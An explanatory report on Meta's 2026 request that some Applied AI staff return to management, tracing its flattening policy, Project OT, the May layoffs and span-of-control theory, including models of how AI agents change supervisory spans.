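# Meta's request that some AI staff become managers again, September 2026

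## What Meta asked its AI staff in September 2026

In September 2026 Meta asked some individual contributors in its Applied AI division whether they wanted to go back to managing people. Individual contributors are employees who have no one reporting to them. The division included former managers who had moved into such jobs.

Meta created its Applied AI division in March 2026 to produce training data and tools for the company's AI models and to help put those models into products. Over the following months, it moved roughly 7,000 employees there. The division started with about 50 direct reports per manager, compared with a usual benchmark of about seven, according to Fortune (2026). The number of people who report directly to a manager is called the manager's span of control.

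Removing layers of management widens spans, because the people who reported to the departed managers now report to those who remain. Meta has called this "flattening" since at least 2023, when some employees welcomed it because the company had managers with only one or two people under them (Fortune, 2023). Meta was still committed to the idea in January 2026, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that "we're elevating individual contributors, and flattening teams", as Paul and Horwitz reported for Reuters in April. In September, Meta was asking some individual contributors whether they would manage teams again.

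### Who reported the request

Public knowledge of the request comes from one Business Insider article, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Other outlets picked up the story within days. TechRadar ran its version on 11 September, and Fortune followed on 12 September with *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026), which credits Business Insider for the news and adds a history of Meta's reorganizations. A short wire item, dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026), also repeats the news secondhand. Because these later articles rely on the same original reporting, they do little to make it more certain.

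Four sources is a respectable number for a story about internal staffing, but Tronco describes them only as familiar with the matter, and what they could know depends on their roles. An engineer who received the question would know how Meta worded it but probably not how many colleagues received it, while someone who planned the reorganization would know both.

Meta did not immediately respond to Tronco's request for comment, and it has neither confirmed nor denied the story in this coverage. Every description of why it asked some AI staff to become managers again therefore comes from someone other than Meta.

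The outlets described the request differently. *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again* (Hale, 2026) has the strongest wording, which suggests that Meta badly needs managers and has trouble finding them. Tronco wrote that Meta had begun asking individual contributors whether they would like to move back into manager roles, and that the move was "reportedly voluntary". dpa-AFX wrote that Meta was asking some of them to return to management, which is slightly firmer than Tronco's wording but much weaker than "begging".

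Tronco's version is the safest to rely on, since it names its source and describes what Meta asked. It doesn't support the word "begging", as it mentions no repeated appeals, incentives or refusals. But it also overstates the news. Tronco opens by writing that Meta is "quietly bringing some managers back", and the Fortune headline has the company rebuilding its management ranks, when the article shows only that Meta asked some staff to become managers again. It has no information on whether any of them agreed or received teams.

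It can be hard to judge from outside how voluntary such a request is, and Meta has used the word "asked" loosely before. In the 2023 flattening, it asked managers and directors to change jobs or leave. Transfers into Applied AI were hardly optional either. Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* described the division's staff as conscripted more than recruited, though Meta later let some of them look for other work inside the company. A request that people could decline freely would be milder than these, and no one has reported a penalty for declining. Still, Meta had laid off about 8,000 people in May, managers disproportionately among them, so an engineer might have hesitated to answer either way, and returning to management could have looked risky.

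### What remains unknown

The coverage lacks most of the facts that would show how large a change this was:

- how many individual contributors Meta asked, and whether it asked only former managers
- how many accepted
- how many direct reports each returning manager would have
- whether returning managers would keep doing engineering work of their own
- why Meta wanted more managers

The fourth item matters because Meta had spent the previous year telling managers to write code, as Fortune noted in presenting Tronco's article. A "manager" at Meta in 2026 could therefore be someone who does little except manage or someone who manages in the time left after programming. Ten new managers of the first kind may free up more time for staff than twenty of the second.

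The latest available figure for the span of control predates the request. In June, Tech Brew listed the measures Meta had proposed to repair morale, including better office kitchens, larger budgets for events and travel, and a cap of about 20 direct reports per manager, down from 50. If all 7,000 people whom Meta moved into Applied AI needed an immediate manager, a span of 50 would require 140 managers and a span of 20 would require 350, or 210 more. The usual benchmark of seven would require 1,000. These numbers are rough, because some of the 7,000 may already have been managers and some have since left the division. The average span under a cap of 20 would also be below 20, which would increase the number of managers needed. Still, the numbers suggest that a serious attempt to apply the cap would mean asking hundreds of people to manage, and that asking a few dozen would help only particular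 teams. It is unclear whether Meta made the September request to carry out the June proposal.

The missing reason matters most to anyone who wants to draw a general lesson from the episode. Tronco and dpa-AFX both place the request within a recent reorganization, which explains its timing but not the problem it was meant to solve. Tronco comments that the move highlights how hard it is to balance efficiency, fast AI development and coordinating staff. That is a journalist's sensible reading, not an explanation from Meta.

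Other reporting from the same year suggests at least three candidates.

One possible explanation is that managers with 50 direct reports could not cope. In March, Fortune interviewed an academic named Spicer about the 50-to-1 structure. He thought flat structures suit software engineering better than most work, because engineers coordinate with their peers and share professional norms. But he still expected managers to be overwhelmed and burn out, and junior staff to go unnoticed. If so, Meta ran into a predictable limit and began to correct for it.

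Another explanation is morale. Tech Brew described the division's work, producing coding puzzles and training data, as reportedly mind-numbing, and quoted one worker who called Applied AI "literally the gulag". Meta's list of remedies included the cap on direct reports alongside kitchens and travel budgets, which suggests that in June the company saw the shortage of managers as partly causing the unhappiness.

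The third candidate is that AI did less than Meta had expected. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reported that Meta had explored cutting some teams by up to 60% under a plan called Project OT, and that it cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. If Meta had expected AI to take over much of its employees' work and then found that it still needed the employees, it would also have still needed people to manage them.

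The first two explanations fit the known facts more directly because they concern the ratio of staff to managers in Applied AI and the complaints of people who worked there. The third would require a longer chain of causes. All three could be true together, but they are inferences that Meta could confirm or rule out by explaining its request.

News coverage from October to early December 2026 appears not to report how many people accepted Meta's request or which teams they were given. Meta could have mentioned the outcome in its *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 21 October. Zuckerberg opened the call by discussing the company's Muse personal agent, its new models and the cost of computing, and did not mention Applied AI or its managers in those opening remarks. Investors rarely hear about staffing in this much detail, so the omission is weak evidence about how the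 request turned out.

### Managing people and overseeing agents

News about managers in an AI division is easy to misread, because people in software companies now supervise both employees and AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task, such as changing a program's code and testing the change, with little human input.

Managing people means setting their priorities, coordinating them, coaching them and judging their work. For example, a manager might lead eight engineers who run an online shop. Customers report that some payments fail in the same week that the team had promised to finish a new search page. The manager decides to fix the payments first, moves two engineers onto the problem and tells the rest of the company that the search page will be late. The manager also notices that a new hire has been stuck for days without asking for help, and pairs that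 person with someone more experienced. At the end of the half-year, the manager writes each engineer's performance review. Managers may use AI in this work. Paul and Horwitz reported that some teams in Reality Labs, Meta's division for headsets and glasses, had fewer managers, who monitored large teams through AI-generated performance reports. The software changes how those managers follow the work, but they are still managing people because the reports are about employees.

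Overseeing agents means checking, correcting and stopping what AI agents do, whoever in the company does the overseeing. *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta, describes how a small team built Forum, a separate app for Facebook groups, with an AI agent taking part in the development. It contrasts two ways of working with AI. In the older one, called human-in-the-loop, an engineer drives every step and the AI helps within it, for instance by completing a function or suggesting a fix. In the newer one, called human-on-the-loop, the agent itself plans a change, writes it, builds the program, runs the tests, corrects its mistakes and repeats the cycle. The engineer sets the goal, watches the run, steps in when the agent strays from the goal and approves the result.

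The Forum team put much of its effort into making that approval meaningful. AI-generated code can look finished when no one has confirmed that it works, and an engineer who has to read and debug a lot of it has only replaced the work of writing with the work of reviewing. So the team counted a task as complete only after it passed automated tests and visual checks. Other agents operated the live app as a user would, tapping through it, reading the screen and reporting anything broken. The engineer then received the change with its test results and a recording of the checks. An engineer still signed off on every outcome the team shipped. Guo and colleagues present human-on-the-loop as a target they have only partly reached. Some stages already ran on their own, while others kept an engineer in each round.

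The engineer in this example needs no direct reports, since an individual contributor can oversee agents all day. A manager of people may never look at an agent's output. If the online shop's manager leaves and no one takes over, the engineers can still review each other's code, but priorities start to clash and the new hire stays stuck. Faulty code reaches customers when the engineers stop checking what their agents produce, no matter how many managers the company employs.

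Managers of employees can affect how well AI agents are overseen, because they influence engineers' time and incentives. A manager can decide how many agents each engineer runs at once, whether careful review counts in a performance rating, and whether a deadline moves when tests find a problem. A manager with 50 direct reports may have little idea how carefully any of them is checking the agents' work. A shortage of managers could therefore, in principle, weaken the oversight of agents too, but the coverage of Meta's request provides no evidence that it does.

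The September reports describe jobs managing people. Meta asked employees whether they wanted to return to manager roles, which some of them had held before Applied AI existed. The known complaints from the division are about compulsory transfers and tedious work, which are problems that a manager of people hears about and sometimes fixes. The returning managers would manage employees whose work is largely to improve AI models, though TechRadar's subtitle, "Meta wants more managers for its AI work", could be misread to mean that Meta needed more people to monitor its AI. Nothing in Tronco's account suggests that Meta had found its agents poorly checked or that it wanted the returning managers to check them. In the Forum project, which Meta's engineers described a month later, the engineers did that checking.

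## How Meta cut its management layers and began to restore them

Meta has thinned its management twice in recent years. In 2023 it gave managers more direct reports but set a limit of about 10. In 2026 it designed Applied AI to have about 50 employees per manager, and within about three months its executives were proposing to partly reverse the change.

### The 2023 flattening

In February 2023 Meta began asking many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave. *Meta is ‘flattening’ its workforce* (Frier and Wagner, 2023) reported that senior managers would pass the message down over the following weeks and that the job cuts would be gradual, one person at a time. Meta had laid off 13% of its staff the previous November, and Zuckerberg still thought the company was too slow and bloated.

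Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a memo to employees on 14 March 2023, which Meta published as *Update on Meta’s Year of Efficiency* (2023). Under the heading "Flatter is faster", he argued that every layer of management slows the flow of information and makes decisions more cautious, because each manager reviews and polishes the work before passing it up. He planned to remove several layers and turn many managers into individual contributors. Individual contributors would also report to managers at almost every level, so that senior people heard directly from those doing the work.

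Zuckerberg also thought Meta was underusing its managers. Many had only a few direct reports. That made sense while the company was growing fast, because new managers could learn on small teams and had room to take on new hires. With slower growth ahead, he wanted to use each manager's full capacity. In the same memo, he announced about 10,000 job cuts and the closing of 5,000 open roles.

But he wrote that "we still believe managing each person is very important," and he generally didn't want managers to have more than 10 direct reports.

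A limit of 10 direct reports per manager still allowed a large cut, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 1,000 employees do the work and every manager has four direct reports. The company needs 250 managers for the employees, 63 more to manage the 250, and so on up to a single head, for a total of 334 managers in five layers. With 10 direct reports each, it needs 111 managers in three layers, and with 50 it needs 21 in two layers. Going from four to 10 therefore saves 223 managers, while going from 10 to 50 saves only another 90 and gives each manager five times as many people. Real companies are less regular, but they also get most of the savings from the first increases in direct reports.

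According to Fortune (2024), Zuckerberg made the 2023 changes permanent after seeing employees "execute better and faster". That was his own impression, and he had an interest in the policy's success. The June 2024 article also reported that Meta was about to reduce its number of vice presidents.

In May 2025, Zuckerberg still defended management for most of the company. Fortune (2025) quoted him saying that anyone who reports to him must be able to manage themselves, and that he holds no regular one-to-one meetings with them. For everyone else, he said, management is "kind of important" and helps people grow. Ten months later, Meta announced a division in which most engineers would have a manager with about 50 direct reports.

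### Applied AI starts with 50 people per manager

Maher Saba, a vice president in Reality Labs, announced the new division, Applied AI, in an internal memo in March 2026. The Wall Street Journal saw the memo, and LeadDev's *Meta’s new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026) summarized it. Saba would lead the division and report to Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. The division would work with the company's Superintelligence Lab on what Saba called "the data engine" for improving its models. It would have one manager for every 50 individual contributors.

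Saba's reported remarks explain what the division was for, but not why a manager there could handle 50 people. The closest thing to a reason is Zuckerberg's remark in January, reported by Fortune (2026), that he was starting to see one very talented person finish projects that used to need big teams. If people can finish projects alone, their manager has less to coordinate, but still has to do 50 performance reviews and notice when someone is stuck.

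The March memo set a ratio of 50 employees to one manager for Applied AI only, but Fortune described it as Meta's target without limiting it to that division. IBTimes UK's *Managers Who Survived Meta's Massive AI Layoff* later reported that some parts of the business had gone from about eight employees per manager to as many as 50. Those parts may have been Applied AI, so there is little evidence that Meta ever applied the ratio to the whole company.

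André Spicer, who heads Bayes Business School in London and studies how people behave in organizations, said of the division, "It's going to end in tragedy is the bottom line" (Zillman, 2026). *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss*, the article that quoted him, put the usual outer limit for a span of control at 25. Spicer expected junior staff to be overlooked, managers to be exhausted, and many of the people in between to lack direction, so that "the loudest people or the problem cases" would take up what attention the manager had. Large flat teams usually sort themselves into smaller groups with makeshift hierarchies. He thought that removing layers would save money in the short term and cause problems in the medium term.

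Spicer also gave a reason to doubt his own forecast, which was that AI might take over some of the work of assigning tasks and counselling employees that usually falls to middle managers. But he had seen a similar hope in the 1980s and 1990s, when companies installed computers and removed middle managers in large numbers. As those companies grew more complex, they hired more middle managers than ever.

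James Stanier, a chief technology officer at the software company Nordhealth, was less gloomy. He told LeadDev that a manager with 50 direct reports can't have every question and decision go through them, or the whole team ends up waiting. Such a team would need to name an owner for each piece of work and routinely share information in writing. The manager would pick the two or three most important matters and work on those in detail.

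Both men based their predictions on general experience, before the division had any results and without knowing how Meta would run it. Stanier described conditions in which a very wide span might work, while Spicer expected it to end badly. Meta didn't respond when Zillman asked how the team would function.

### Project OT

Applied AI was part of a larger plan that became public only in August 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reported that Zuckerberg and his senior executives had drawn up Project OT, short for "Organization Transformation", at a retreat in Hawaii in January. Under the plan, AI would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of highly skilled staff would oversee it.

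The investigation is based on much better evidence than the coverage of the September request. Its reporter, Katie Paul, had scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and spoke to more than 20 people with knowledge of the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Meta confirmed much of the story.

The basic unit of the plan was the pod, a team of three to five people who rely on AI agents. Meta had been trying out pods since 2025, when Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, set up five, each with two or three engineers and a designer. According to Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*, they had to produce prototypes in four weeks instead of following the usual six-month planning cycle. By October, Meta was encouraging other teams to copy the model through an internal guide called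 the AI-Native Playbook. The January plan combined this existing experiment with large job cuts.

Under the playbook, a pod would replace a team of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all take the title "builder". Middle management layers would disappear, and daily priorities, which managers normally set, would come from "agent-assisted analysis". At least 11 Meta units had adopted pods by June 2026.

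To run the pods, Meta split the manager's job between two roles, an arrangement it called the "village approach". A senior unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people, while pod leads would handle the daily work without formal management authority, TechSpot reported.

A unit head might have 40 people in ten pods of four. If a pod lead notices that an engineer's work has slipped for a month, the lead can talk to the engineer and reassign some tasks, but has no say in the formal performance rating. The unit head decides the rating while also keeping track of 39 other people, and probably relies on what the lead reports. One employee who led a pod complained in an internal post of having neither manager training nor access to the tools for rating staff.

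The unit in this example still has ten people coordinating work. Meta had taken away the title and powers of middle managers, but much of the job remained. This arrangement resembles the makeshift hierarchy Spicer expected, except that Meta designed it.

Very small teams have other weaknesses. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter on software engineering, says a healthy rota for answering emergency alerts needs at least six engineers, which is more than a whole pod. If one person is on holiday, another is ill and a third has an appointment, a pod of five is down to two. But he thinks a small team can beat a larger one when its members are very senior and know their systems well.

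#### The planned cuts

Replacing ten specialists with a pod of four cuts a team by 60%. Executives explored cuts of up to that size for many teams, in two waves, in May and November. Some employees would move to new units and others would lose their jobs. Meta would also close open positions and push out employees it rated poor performers. One human resources executive projected that the company would lose at least as large a share of its staff as it had about three years earlier, when it cut around 25%.

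Meta acknowledged the project and the two waves but disputed what the 60% figure meant. It said the figure came from scenarios for certain teams, that the exercise excluded several major units, and that it never intended to cut 60% of the company. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* adds that, according to Meta, the scenarios always included moving people to other work instead of laying them off. Meta described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority work, such as producing training data.

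The reply is compatible with the Reuters report, which also described scenarios for particular teams. The 60% was the largest cut executives considered for any team, and the 25% was one executive's projection for the company. Gergely guesses that Meta planned to lay off 30–40% of all staff. Meta says it cancelled the second wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs, so it may never have had a firm total.

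Meta also connected the project to Applied AI in its statement. It said the planning exercise led to the transfer of thousands of employees to "priority work on several newly-established teams".

### The cuts and transfers of May 2026

On 18 May Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told staff in a memo that 7,000 employees would move into new groups working on AI products. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026), Gale explained the move by saying the new structure would be "flatter", with "smaller teams", which she believed would make people more productive and their work more rewarding.

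On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff. Counting the transfers, nearly one employee in five lost a job or was given a new one within days.

In his own memo, Zuckerberg wrote that "success isn't a given" in AI and that employees appreciated having more ownership and less bureaucracy. He did not expect further company-wide layoffs that year. *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also gives a financial reason. Meta had just told investors that it would spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, as much as about double the previous year's total, and Reuters had reported in March that the company was preparing layoffs partly to offset the cost of AI infrastructure. The layoffs hit managers disproportionately, which saved money on salaries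 and fitted Zuckerberg's long-held view that management layers slow a company down.

Some experienced managers kept their jobs but lost their teams. IBTimes UK reported on an engineering manager who wrote on LinkedIn about surviving the layoffs but becoming an individual contributor again. The manager called the change "suboptimal" and was open to offers from elsewhere. Large American technology companies treat management and engineering as parallel careers, so such a move needn't mean lower pay, but it can make a later return to leadership harder. Some of the managers who lost their teams were in Applied AI.

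#### How many people went to Applied AI

Sources disagree about the division's size. Tronco wrote that Meta reassigned roughly 7,000 employees to it. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) put the number at roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers, and Stan's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026) described a unit of 6,500 people in June.

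The 7,000 figure probably counts everyone transferred into AI work, while 6,500 counts the people in Applied AI. According to Bloomberg, Gale's memo said each of the 7,000 would join "one of several new groups", so Applied AI can't have received all of them if the other groups received anyone. The reports don't make clear whether the 6,500 includes staff who were in Applied AI before May. The 6,500 figure is better for working out how many managers the division needed, though the difference is small.

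The teams these people left also suffered. TechSpot reported that transfers and layoffs had shrunk some engineering units by as much as 30% by the end of May. Gergely spoke with teams that had lost key engineers to data work, along with knowledge nobody else on the team had.

### The retreat from June

Within weeks, in a June memo reported by WIRED, Bosworth conceded that the company had done an "atrocious job" of introducing the reorganization. He wrote that executives had undermined employees' trust that Meta would value their expertise and that their careers would advance. Tech Brew noted that Meta admitted explaining the reorganization badly but largely stood by the reorganization itself.

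The proposed limit of about 20 direct reports per manager would bring Meta only partway back to its earlier practice, since 20 is still twice the limit that Zuckerberg set in 2023. It is below the upper limit of 25 that Zillman cited.

Meta loosened the compulsory transfers too. It first proposed letting Applied AI engineers apply for other jobs at the company, then promised in a late-June memo to "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to help with the training work, according to The State of AI. Most of them had learned of their transfer from a surprise email about six weeks earlier. TechSpot reported that Meta let some employees return to their former teams, but it's unclear how many left.

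By then, the share of favourable responses in Pulse, Meta's half-year staff survey, had fallen from 74% to 55%. It's hard to say how much of the fall had to do with managers, because the survey covered the whole company, most of which never had 50 people per manager. In the same months, Meta laid off a tenth of its staff and required tracking software on US employees' computers, recording their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. Many employees believed they were training their own replacements. The layoffs and the tracking could each have lowered the score, even if the number of people per manager had stayed the same.

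At a town hall in July, Zuckerberg admitted that he had expected too much of AI agents. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026) quoted him as saying that, since at least the spring, progress on agents had not sped up as Meta had hoped. He still expected benefits within three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027. Meta's internal data had already shown that agents were producing much more code without a matching rise in new features for users.

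Zuckerberg cancelled the November layoffs two months before the July remarks, and Reuters could not establish why. By 19 May he had several possible reasons, including employees' anger, disappointing data on agents and investors' doubts about the spending. Meta kept much of the plan, and Engadget reported that parts of the company still used smaller AI-assisted teams after the layoffs stopped.

### How many managers the June limit would require

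The estimate based on 6,500 people is slightly lower than the earlier estimate based on 7,000. The table shows how many immediate managers Applied AI would need, depending on how many people each one supervises.

| Direct reports per manager | Where the number comes from | Managers needed for 6,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Applied AI at its launch | 130 |
| 25 | Usual outer limit, according to Zillman | 260 |
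| 20 | Meta's proposal in June 2026 | 325 |
| 10 | Zuckerberg's general limit in 2023 | 650 |
| 7 | Team size that Spicer considers about right | about 930 |

Going from 50 employees per manager to 20 would require 195 more managers, bringing the total from 130 to 325. At 20 to 1, those 325 would need about 17 managers of their own, compared with three for the original 130 at 50 to 1.

Departures would reduce the need for more managers but probably not eliminate it. If a third of the 6,500 had left by September, the remaining 4,300 or so would still need about 217 managers, 87 more than the division started with. The original 130 would be enough to stay within the limit only if the division shrank by 60%, to 2,600 people, and no one has reported departures on that scale.

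The June proposal alone could therefore explain why Meta was asking individual contributors about management jobs in September. This is an inference, since neither Meta nor reporters covering the request have linked the two, but it fits the circumstances. Meta had just laid off thousands of people and scrapped plans to fill 6,000 open positions, so hiring hundreds of managers from outside would have been awkward. Applied AI already employed people who had managed teams at Meta, and its leaders had good reason to ask for volunteers after the resentment over compulsory transfers.

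The inference would fail if Meta never acted on the proposal or if it found the managers in other divisions. Three months is also a fairly long delay for a measure meant to calm an angry workforce, though reorganizing several thousand people could easily take that long.

### Why Meta might have wanted managers back

The limit of 20 does not show what problem Meta was trying to solve. Some evidence supports each of the three explanations raised earlier: poor coordination under overstretched managers, low morale, and disappointing AI agents.

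#### Coordination

Spicer expected managers with 50 direct reports to be swamped, and Stanier warned of a bottleneck if every decision had to pass through one person. Meta's proposal to lower the number of direct reports would make sense if either problem had appeared. The complaint from the pod lead without rating tools also shows that some employees were unsure who was in charge of what, although it doesn't appear to come from Applied AI.

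Nobody has reported direct evidence of coordination failures inside the division, such as teams duplicating work or waiting weeks for decisions. Much of what the teams produced was coding puzzles for training data, which engineers can write separately with little coordination. Meta says the division's data helped train a model that the company released in July, so some work was getting done despite the wide spans. Coordination would matter more for the division's other task, putting models into products, because that involves teams across the company with their own priorities.

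#### Morale and departures

The timing suggests that Meta proposed the limit on direct reports to improve morale, since it was trying to win back employees at the time. Bosworth's memo was about trust and careers, which managers directly affect. An engineer who has just moved to a new division needs someone who knows their past work and can argue for it when ratings are due. A manager with 50 people to rate can do this properly for only a few.

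There is less evidence about departures. Gergely wrote of a "resignation wave" that began with the May layoffs and reassignments, but did not say how many people left Applied AI or why. Adding managers would also not fix some of the main complaints. Writing puzzles is just as repetitive on a team of 20, and a smaller team would not remove the tracking software or bring back laid-off colleagues.

Meta may also have been trying to keep its former managers from leaving. Some had lost their teams in May, and at least one was openly looking for another job. Offering them teams again could persuade them to stay, even if their engineers were doing well without more supervision. This is also an inference, but it would explain why Meta asked people whether they wanted to manage instead of appointing them.

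#### Agents that did less than Meta expected

Project OT depended on AI agents to do much of the work that employees had been doing, and on AI software to take over some of the work of managers. The playbook gave AI a role in setting daily priorities, and unspecified "AI systems" would help unit heads look after 30 to 50 people each. If the help for unit heads fell short, they would have been left looking after that many people with little support, and bringing back managers would be the obvious remedy.

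Zuckerberg's July remarks make this plausible, but they were about the progress of agents in general, and no one has published evidence on how well the management software worked. Meta declined to explain what the "AI systems" were and said only that people decided ratings and promotions.

The evidence favours low morale and overstretched managers over disappointing AI as the main reason for the request. The September reports mention only Applied AI, which had the highest reported ratio of staff to managers and some of the company's angriest employees. Executives had proposed limiting the number of staff per manager while trying to calm them. If disappointing AI were the main reason, Meta should have been restoring managers wherever it had relied on AI to replace them, including the 11 or more units with pods. A similar request in those units would be a good reason to reconsider.

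## Theory: how many people, and how many AI agents, one person can supervise

A manager who meets each direct report for half an hour a week spends 25 hours a week in meetings with 50 direct reports, the ratio Applied AI started with, or 10 hours with 20, the limit Meta proposed in June. In a 40-hour week, the manager of 50 has 15 hours left to set priorities, deal with other teams and read what the engineers have written. If each performance review also takes three hours to prepare, a round of 50 takes almost four working weeks and a round of 20 takes a week and a half.

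The manager could meet each person once a month instead, which would cut the 25 hours to about six. So the time budget shows how much attention each person loses as the span widens, but it doesn't set a limit by itself. It is harder to work out when that loss begins to damage the work.

### Rules of thumb

The best-known answers are single numbers, and little evidence supports them. Spicer told Zillman that research had settled on seven people per manager, "give or take a few", but Zillman's article names no study for this and gives no source for the idea that 25 is the upper limit. Many companies ignore the benchmark of seven. The average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, according to figures from the polling company Gallup that Zillman cites.

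Older rules were stricter and had even less evidence behind them. In 1921 the British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote that the average brain can handle "from three to six other brains". At a dinner around the same time, the president of General Electric said that the eight or nine people reporting to him were too many and that he was reorganizing to have four or five. Management writers cited both remarks as evidence for years.

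Theory also gives a reason to distrust any single number. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979) uses a mathematical model of a very simple company to find the spans that minimize total costs, meaning managers' wages plus the cost of slow decisions. The best spans are narrow near the top and wider towards the bottom, and they become more equal as delays grow more costly relative to wages.

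### Counting relationships

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, made the first well-known attempt to give the limit a theoretical basis. In *Relationship in Organization* (first published in 1933), Graicunas (1937) argued that managers underestimate their load because they count only the people who report to them, not the relationships among those people or the ways in which people behave differently in a group.

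In his example, Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom has a relationship with each of them, which makes two. Dick's view of Harry and Harry's view of Dick make two more. Tom also deals with Dick while Harry is present and with Harry while Dick is present, for a total of six. With n direct reports, the number of relationships is:

n × (2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

The total number of relationships is 44 with four direct reports, 100 with five and 490 with seven. Graicunas concluded that a manager of non-routine work should have at most five direct reports and probably only four. He pointed out that adding the fifth person increases the capacity to work by about 20% but more than doubles the number of relationships.

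For 20 people the formula gives about 10 million relationships, and for 50 people about 28 quadrillion. Nobody could attend to that many, yet some managers with 20 direct reports do well. The formula overstates the load because it counts every group that could form, and in a team of 50 almost none of those groups will ever meet. Graicunas also gave every relationship the same weight, while admitting that he had no way to assign weights. If he had counted only individuals and pairs, the total would have been n², or 400 for 20 people and 2,500 for 50.

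His limit of four or five does not follow from the formula either. The formula shows how quickly the number of relationships grows, but he guessed how many a supervisor can watch. He set the maximum at 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 involving groups, which are exactly the numbers that a team of four produces.

Graicunas did recognize that a supervisor's load depends on how much people's work overlaps, which matters for Applied AI. He made an exception for routine work and for subordinates whose jobs do not overlap. A British divisional general in the First World War had six direct reports, more than the rule allowed, but three of them commanded similar infantry brigades that had little regular business with one another. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) goes further and holds that the principle does not apply at the lowest level of supervision, where managers can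 follow repetitive work through individual output figures and senior workers often lead informally.

By this reasoning, a manager in Applied AI could supervise more people who write coding puzzles than people who put models into products. Nickols (2011) reviewed the formulas and the arguments over them in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* and concluded that the number of people one manager can supervise remains a judgment call.

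### Questions that reach the manager

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model in which a manager's span depends on the amount of work instead of the number of relationships. Employees solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to someone who knows more, whom the model treats as the manager. The manager spends time only on the problems passed up, so the span reaches its limit when employees' questions fill the manager's time.

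Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a two-level version in which the span is:

span = 1 / (h × u)

Here u is the share of problems that employees pass up to their manager, and h is the time the manager spends on each question, as a fraction of the time an employee spends on one problem. The manager spends this time even when they don't know the answer.

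Suppose each engineer takes on one problem a week and passes one in five to the manager, who spends four hours on each. One in five makes u 0.2, and four hours is a tenth of a 40-hour week, so h is 0.1. The span is then 1 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50. The 50 engineers send up 10 problems a week, which take all 40 of the manager's hours.

If the engineers are less experienced and refer half of their problems upward, the same manager can support only 20 of them. Both 50 and 20 could therefore be sensible ratios for different teams at Meta, and a company that moves thousands of people into unfamiliar work should expect more questions at first.

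#### When AI speeds up the work

AI can change both the number of problems that engineers take on and the share they pass up to their managers. If r is the rate of work compared with before AI, the formula becomes span = 1 / (h × u × r). The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Problems per engineer per week | Share passed up | Manager's hours per question | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
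| Before AI | 1 | 20% | 4 | 50 |
| AI triples the rate of work | 3 | 20% | 4 | about 17 |
| AI also answers two-thirds of the questions | 3 | 6.7% | 4 | 50 |
| The remaining questions are harder | 3 | 6.7% | 6 | about 33 |

If AI only makes engineers faster, each manager can supervise fewer of them. Fifty engineers working at triple speed would send up 30 questions a week, which would take 120 hours of the manager's time. For one manager to keep supervising 50 engineers, AI has to reduce the share of tasks that raise questions by the same factor as it speeds up the work. Even that may not be enough, because AI will probably handle the easy questions first and leave the manager with the slow ones, as in the last row.

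Under the formula, engineers who finish work three times as fast need fewer managers only if they have also stopped asking for help. A company cannot tell from output figures whether they have.

The formula is also optimistic because it leaves the manager no slack. If questions arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a queue forms well before the manager is fully busy. In the simplest queueing model, a manager with 40 of the engineers in the first row is busy 80% of the time, and a question waits an average of 16 working hours before the manager gets to it. With 45 engineers, the average wait is 36 hours, nearly a full working week. This is the bottleneck that Stanier described, and a company that cares about speed would want to give each manager well under the theoretical maximum number of engineers.

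#### What Ide and Talamàs add

Ide and Talamàs put AI agents into Garicano's model. Every person and agent has a level of knowledge, the share of problems they can solve alone. "Workers" take on the problems, and more knowledgeable "solvers" help them. AI agents can do either job, and all of them know the same amount. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource.

The results depend on how much the AI knows. Ide and Talamàs call it basic if it knows as much as people who were workers before AI arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as people who were solvers. Basic AI makes routine work cheaper, which increases demand for solvers, and some human workers become solvers. The most knowledgeable solvers now supervise AI agents, which ask for help more often than their former human workers did, so their spans shrink. Solvers whose former workers knew less than the AI get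 wider spans. Advanced AI pushes some solvers into routine work but widens the spans of all those who remain solvers.

In one of their numerical examples, answering a question takes half as long as working on a problem, and knowledge is spread evenly across the population. Before AI, the most knowledgeable solver can help about 8.5 people. That solver can supervise about 3.5 AI agents if the agents solve 42.5% of problems alone, and about 13 if they solve 85%.

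So AI may narrow spans while it is mediocre and widen them once it is good. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) extends the same model in another way, with a similar result. Under some conditions, the best span falls and then rises as a company automates more of its employees' work.

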